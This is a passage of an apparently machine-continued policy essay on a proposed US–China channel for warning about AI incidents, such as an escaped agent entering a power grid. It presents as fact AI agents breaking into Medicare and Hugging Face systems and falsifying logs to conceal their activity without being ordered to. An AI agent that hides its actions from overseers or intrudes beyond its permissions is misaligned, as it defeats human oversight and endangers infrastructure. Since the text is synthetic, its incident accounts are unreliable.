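A warning could not undo damage done in the first hour. A wrecked generator has to be replaced, and a blackout can spread through a grid in minutes. The warning would also not cover any copies of the program that the American company did not know about. The most optimistic assumption in the example is that the company's alarm comes after 20 minutes, since OpenAI took up to 54 days to record the Medicare break-in.

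### Accident or attack?

The warning might do the most good in a military headquarters. Chinese investigators might trace the intrusion to American servers, perhaps during a dispute over Taiwan, and have to decide whether the United States is preparing to cut off the Chinese province's electricity. If they think it is, they may advise their leaders to strike back at American networks before the power is cut. Tom's Hardware's *US and China propose hotline to de-escalate AI threats* describes a worse possibility, in which an automated system responds to a supposed attack and triggers another country's system before people can intervene.

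An AI accident can look deliberate. During the break-in at Hugging Face, OpenAI's agents tried to hide their activity by falsifying logs, according to VOA. Investigators would normally take concealment as a sign of hostile intent, but in that case nobody had ordered the agents to do this.

A warning that an incident was an accident should make investigators less suspicious of an attack, but how much less depends on how often they expect false warnings. Suppose, for illustration, that they initially put the chance of a deliberate attack at 70%. They expect Washington to send a warning in 90% of accidents and a false one, as cover, in 20% of attacks. A warning should then lower their estimate to about 34%, or (0.7 × 0.2) / (0.7 × 0.2 + 0.3 × 0.9). If they expect a false warning in 60% of attacks, their estimate should fall only to about 61%.

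The United States can therefore make its warning more believable by including information that an attacker would not want to give away, such as a list of every account and machine the agent used. The power company can use this list to remove the intruder completely. A government that was really attacking would lose its access by sending the list, so it has less reason to do so than to simply claim that the intrusion was an accident.

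The channel also makes silence more dangerous. In the first version of the example, investigators who receive no warning should raise the chance of an attack from 70% to 95%. This assumes that Washington would report 90% of accidents. If companies notice so few of their accidents that only 30% lead to a warning, silence should raise the chance only to 73%. A government that overestimates how well its rival watches its AI companies could mistake an undetected accident for an act of war. Both governments would be safer if they told each other honestly how much their companies monitor, although both will be reluctant to admit how little that may be.

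### An earlier promise and earlier hotlines

China and the United States have tried to limit cyber conflict before. In September 2015, Xi and President Barack Obama agreed that neither government would steal trade secrets through computer networks to benefit its companies, or knowingly support such theft. They also planned a hotline for problems that arose in handling each other's requests for help. The White House's *President Xi Jinping’s State Visit to the United States* (2015) presented the visit as an effort to "constructively manage our differences".

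It is hard to tell whether the 2015 promise reduced theft. The security firm FireEye reported in 2016 that Chinese intrusions had fallen, but the decline had begun in mid-2014, more than a year before the agreement. By 2018 American officials were accusing China of breaking the promise. The promise covered only theft meant to help companies, so governments remained free to spy for their own purposes. GTG-1002's targets in 2025 included chemical manufacturers. Even if Anthropic is right to blame the Chinese state, an outsider cannot easily tell whether the hackers were working for a ministry or for a Chinese competitor.

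The 2015 agreement was more demanding than the incident channel will be, because it required each government to give up something it might want. Neither government gains when an American company's AI agent accidentally gets into a Chinese power grid. But the agreement lost much of its value within about three years as relations worsened, and the same could happen to the channel.

Some commentators have compared the channel to the Cold War "red telephone", a line that Washington and Moscow set up in 1963. It carried written messages, which are easier to translate accurately and harder to misunderstand than a hurried call. During the Arab–Israeli war of 1967, the United States used it to explain that American aircraft were flying to help a damaged American ship and were not joining the war. A warning about an escaped AI agent would also be meant to explain something alarming before the other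 side guesses at the reason. But the American government may know much less about a private company's agent than it knew about its own aircraft.

A line is also useless if nobody answers it. The G8 countries' cybercrime contacts often did not answer, even though those governments were on much better terms than the United States and China are now. American and Russian officers avoided this problem during the Year 2000 rollover by sitting together in Colorado, but that arrangement lasted only about two weeks. A permanent channel needs paid staff at both ends, regular test messages and a drill every few months. Tests between technical staff alone would not be enough, because a political leader may prefer not to answer in a crisis.

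### Hopes and fears in Washington

Supporters expect modest benefits from the channel. *Before the first AI crisis* (Kelly, Mishra and Murphy, 2026) argues that the two governments need "a habit of talking" before an emergency. Chris McGuire, a former White House official at the Council on Foreign Relations, thinks dialogue could help each government understand the risks and build some confidence. He also thinks the summit's limited results may be close to the most that relations allow. Analysts cited in CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026) saw value in the summit's working groups because the groups could stop disputes from escalating.

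A common worry is that a warning would reveal weaknesses on both sides. Beijing would learn from an American notice about an escaped agent what an unreleased model can do and how its safeguards failed. The American government would also find out how to get into a Chinese grid, because the model's developer would tell it. Triolo thinks the channel could remain useful when tension is high, but that whether it lasts depends on how the two governments protect sensitive information.

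As with warnings among allies, the sender could leave out the method, since the power company mainly needs to know which accounts to cancel. If the agent used an unknown flaw, the developer could report it to the software's maker through coordinated disclosure. But other power companies would remain exposed until the patch arrived.

The channel could also give attackers an excuse. A state caught breaking into a rival's grid could blame a runaway agent. This objection is serious because companies do have such accidents, so the excuse would sound plausible. But states already deny their attacks without a channel, and a state that sent a false warning with a full list of accounts would lose its access. Both governments could reduce the incentive to send false warnings by agreeing that a warning does not release the sender from responsibility for the damage, although a harsh penalty could also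 discourage honest warnings.

Distrust between the companies is another obstacle. In September, American agencies accused six Chinese companies, including DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and Alibaba, of distillation and said the Chinese government was probably aware of it. Beijing called the accusation groundless. The Straits Times also gives the lack of private-sector involvement as a reason to doubt that the alert system will work. This seems right, since the companies would be the first to know about most accidents.

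In September, Trump was reluctant to add AI guardrails because he wanted to preserve America's lead. He later told CBS that he did not oppose them as long as they did not leave the country second to China, according to World Journal's *貝森特：別對美中AI監管抱持幻想*. The channel is compatible with both positions because it does not restrict what anyone can build.

### Arguments from China

Chinese writers on AI governance mostly want something broader than a bilateral US–China channel. The World Internet Conference's *Advancing a Global Framework for AI Safety and Governance* (2025) calls for a global system centred on the United Nations, arguing that AI risks cross borders, so no country can control them alone or escape their effects. Zeng Yi of the Chinese Academy of Sciences and Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh of the University of Cambridge led the work, and the contributors included Alibaba Cloud, Tencent and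 Chinese government research bodies.

They also object to export controls, which they argue have failed to stop AI from spreading, may weaken the countries that impose them, and make everyone less willing to cooperate on safety. The strong results of the Chinese model Kimi K3 partly support the first claim, but nobody knows how good Chinese models would be with unlimited chips. The claim about cooperation looks more convincing after Shenzhen, where the new chip controls overshadowed the talks. Beijing could easily retaliate by not responding to messages on the channel. The two governments would be wise to keep the channel separate from their trade negotiations, although Bessent and He have handled both.

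Asia Times (2026) reported in July that Chinese state media and some commentators thought the Trump administration wanted AI talks because it feared that China was gaining the upper hand. A centre at Fudan University (2026) considers the long-term prospects for cooperation on AI "promising", while Zhu Feng of Nanjing University thinks summits are unlikely to change relations much. These two views are compatible, because governments can exchange warnings even if the rest of their relationship doesn't improve.

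The case for a UN-centred system is strongest for countries outside the deal. If an American or Chinese agent entered a power grid in Indonesia, neither of the September texts would require anyone to warn the Indonesian government. A UN system could cover every country, but it would need the consent of governments that have so far agreed on no new norms for AI. The United States and China could provide part of that coverage sooner by promising to send a third country the same warning, through the UN's directory of contacts, whenever an American or Chinese agent enters its systems.
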